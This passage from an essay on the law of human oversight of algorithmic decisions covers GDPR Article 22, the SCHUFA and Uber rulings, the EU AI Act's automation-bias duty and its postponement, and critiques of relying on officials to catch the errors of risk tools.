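European data protection law instead restricts decisions that no person makes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply where a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the result.

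An agency could evade a rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding an employee who clicks "approve". In a study for the Council of Europe, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) observed that many of the risks are similar for fully and partly automated decisions, since people may rubber-stamp a computer's advice for lack of time, context or skill. European regulators have tried to prevent such evasion by advising that human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court applied this idea to Uber, which had dismissed drivers after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

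In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which calculates the chance that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court reasoned that if this were so, the woman would have no remedy, because SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision and the lender could not explain the score.

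The GDPR takes the opposite view of secrecy from Loomis. A February 2025 ruling, about an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down, held that a company must explain which personal data it used and how, in terms the person can follow. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. Under that approach, Northpointe could have kept its formula from competitors but would have had to show it to the justices. However, the GDPR doesn't govern criminal sentencing. A separate European directive covers police and criminal courts and similarly restricts purely automated decisions.

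Whether a lender draws strongly on a score is a difficult question of fact. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If its own checks would have led it to refuse 90 of them anyway, the score changed few decisions, but if it would otherwise have refused only 20, the score changed most of them. The bank's records look the same in both cases. After the ruling, SCHUFA said its customers had told it that scores were important but not usually decisive on their own.

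A Wisconsin judge and a German lender therefore face similar incentives. The judge must say that other factors supported the sentence, and the lender benefits if it can say that other factors mattered. Either can write this in the file without changing how the decision is made. A court could learn more from a provisional decision recorded before the judge or lender saw the score.

### A duty to be aware of automation bias

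The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has the most detailed rules for the person who receives the advice. They apply to "high-risk" systems, including tools that assess claims for public benefits, assess the risk that someone will commit a crime, or help judges research and apply the law. A simple points table such as the PSA may fall outside the Act, because the Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its output.

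The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. But lawmakers may drop this second check if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration and border control, where a false match could lead to an arrest.

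Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first European law to name a cognitive bias. They found no explanation in its history for why it names only automation bias. It omits algorithm aversion and selective adherence, though selective adherence could do as much harm as automation bias to the people a system assesses.

Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act assigns the duty to the wrong party. Article 14 makes the supplier responsible for awareness of automation bias. The bias depends partly on the screen design, which the supplier controls, but also on workload, training and whether staff must answer for their decisions, which the agency controls. A separate article requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention the bias. They think courts could read the two articles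 together, so that agencies share the duty. Otherwise, they warn, suppliers may do no more than put a notice in the manual.

Enforcement would still be hard. One wrong decision doesn't prove automation bias, because the overseer may have examined the case carefully and agreed with the system. Proof usually takes many decisions or an experiment. An expert might look for indirect signs, such as time stamps showing that an official approved each case within seconds. Many cases also have no agreed right answer. If four of ten male applicants and three of ten female applicants reach a job interview, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. A supplier whose own benchmark is 80 per cent would flag this as unfair, but the employer's overseer may look at the applications and reasonably disagree.

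None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Duty | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| No predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Since February 2025 |
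| Suppliers and users of AI must support their staff's understanding of it | Since February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Article 14 on human oversight, and the agency's duty to choose competent overseers | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for unchanged systems that public authorities already use on that date | 2 August 2030 |

Only one of these duties now in force concerns the skill of staff, and the July amendment weakened it considerably. Employers do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an official uses a high-risk system to make a decision about them. That right was not postponed, but the rules defining high-risk systems were, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

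### Notice, reasons and appeal elsewhere

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments and covers tools that assist officials as well as those that replace them. A department answers a questionnaire that assigns its system one of four impact levels, and publishes the result. Software may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. This requirement makes sense only if human judgement improves those high-impact decisions.

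In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, train the people who operate it and provide human oversight. Agency officials can waive these requirements. The memorandum doesn't apply to courts or to states, so it wouldn't have affected Loomis or the PSA.

| Rules | What the person learns | Reasons | Ways to object |
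|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin courts | The scores and the answers behind them, not the formula | The judge's reasons apart from the score | Appeal against the sentence |
| GDPR, for automated decisions | That software made the decision | How the person's data led to the result | Request a human review, contest the decision |
| Canadian federal departments | Notice before the decision | An explanation, fuller for weightier decisions | The department must tell the person how to challenge the decision |
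| US federal agencies | Public lists of AI systems in use | No general duty in the memorandum | Human review and appeal where appropriate |

Some courts have preferred to ban AI from decision-making. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, India, forbade judges and staff in the state's district courts to use AI to reach findings or judgments. They may use approved tools for limited purposes, such as translation, if a person checks the output, and courts must record each use. Such a rule avoids the question of how much weight a judge may give to an AI's advice. But people can easily break it in private, as Judge Neals found when an intern ignored his ban, and the record includes only the uses they choose to enter.

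Notice and outside appeal may be the most useful of these protections, though they are the least ambitious. Notice lets people point out a wrong input, and an outside appeal can correct an error even if the official missed it. But appeals help only those who make them, and many of the people Michigan wrongly accused never appealed. A successful appeal also does not always change the system, as Robodebt showed.

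### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who co-wrote the experiment on bail and home-improvement loans, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 does. Others stress the official's discretion, as the Loomis ruling does, or call for meaningful human involvement, as the AI Act now does. Green argues that the evidence shows people cannot do what any of these policies require of them.

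If that is right, the policies may be harmful as well as ineffective. A legislature that would refuse to let a flawed tool decide alone may approve it as an adviser because it expects officials to catch the tool's mistakes. When they don't, the supplier can say its tool only gave advice, and the agency can say a trained person made the decision. Green calls this a false sense of security that lets both escape accountability.

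Green would move the burden from the individual official to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and could reject it. Amsterdam came close to the first stage when it piloted its welfare model on live applications and then dropped it. By contrast, the Loomis ruling let judges use COMPAS at sentencing before anyone had validated it in Wisconsin.

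Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges override algorithms at high rates, and conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. This counts against the fear that judges will simply obey, but not against Green's claim that people oversee algorithms badly. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city oversaw theirs badly, although they overrode more than half of its advice to detain. Better evidence against Green comes from child protection, where Allegheny's screeners often resisted scores that were wrong, which suggests his conclusion is too general. People can oversee a tool if they have information it lacks and the power to act on it, but a law that orders them to be vigilant doesn't give them that information.

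A second reply is that a human decision-maker serves purposes besides accuracy. A defendant can speak to a judge, who must give reasons that a higher court can examine. She can also show mercy to a 19-year-old whose age raises his score, as Virginia's judges did. These are good reasons to keep a person in charge, which Green's proposal allows, but they don't justify assuming that she will also correct the tool's errors. That assumption lets weak tools into use. An appeal may not correct the errors either if the higher court understands the tool no better than the lower one did, which Abrahamson admitted was the case in Wisconsin.

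The hardest question for Green is how much proof to demand. If advice cut a court's errors from 20 to 18 in every 100 cases, a trial would need about 6,000 cases in each group to detect the change reliably by the usual statistical standards. That assumes every error is visible, and in bail cases some aren't. Few counties could run a trial that large. Meanwhile, defendants would face judges who have never had to prove that they predict well unaided. A strict rule could therefore keep out useful tools along with bad ones. A more workable rule would require strong evidence for tools that can lead to detention or the loss of benefits, and accept a pilot with close monitoring for the rest.

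Democratic review has weaknesses too. Voters might approve the token oversight that Green objects to, since participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment didn't rate it lower. Reviewers also depend on what the agency tells them, as Australia's Cabinet did when it approved Robodebt.

### What a test of a safeguard would measure

A safeguard works if officials reject more bad advice without a matching increase in the good advice they reject, so counting overrides is not enough. Suppose a tool is right in 700 of 1,000 cases, and a judge overrides 70 of the right recommendations and 60 of the wrong ones. She gets 700 − 70 + 60 = 690 cases right. A warning then makes her twice as sceptical of everything, so she overrides 140 right recommendations and 120 wrong ones. She now follows 180 wrong recommendations instead of 240, which appears to reduce automation bias, but she gets only 680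 cases right. If the warning had doubled only her overrides of wrong advice, she would have got 750 right. An agency required only to make her "aware" of the bias would have complied in both cases.

*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the Wisconsin cautions on 878 laypeople, who saw machine predictions about 50 past defendants whose later conduct was known. The court's warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions, and did not make them better at identifying the people who reoffended. Using plainer wording or telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were made little difference. When the researchers combined strong graphic warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, participants followed the advice less, but the drop was larger when the advice was close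 to the truth.

The study's participants were laypeople deciding on bail from short descriptions, not judges passing sentence. A judge might use the cautions better, or might stop reading them after seeing them in many files. Still, the study is direct evidence on the remedy the Wisconsin court chose, and it is discouraging. The court had no such study in 2016, but it did say that the cautions should change as new data arrived.

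Tests of other safeguards are scarcer. The targeted course in Pakistan changed how judges used their chatbot, but nobody measured whether they caught more of its errors. Article 14 does not yet apply, so its effect has not been tested. An agency preparing for December 2027 could cheaply test whether a safeguard helps staff catch errors by planting errors in the scores of closed cases and giving the training or the warning to a random half of its staff.
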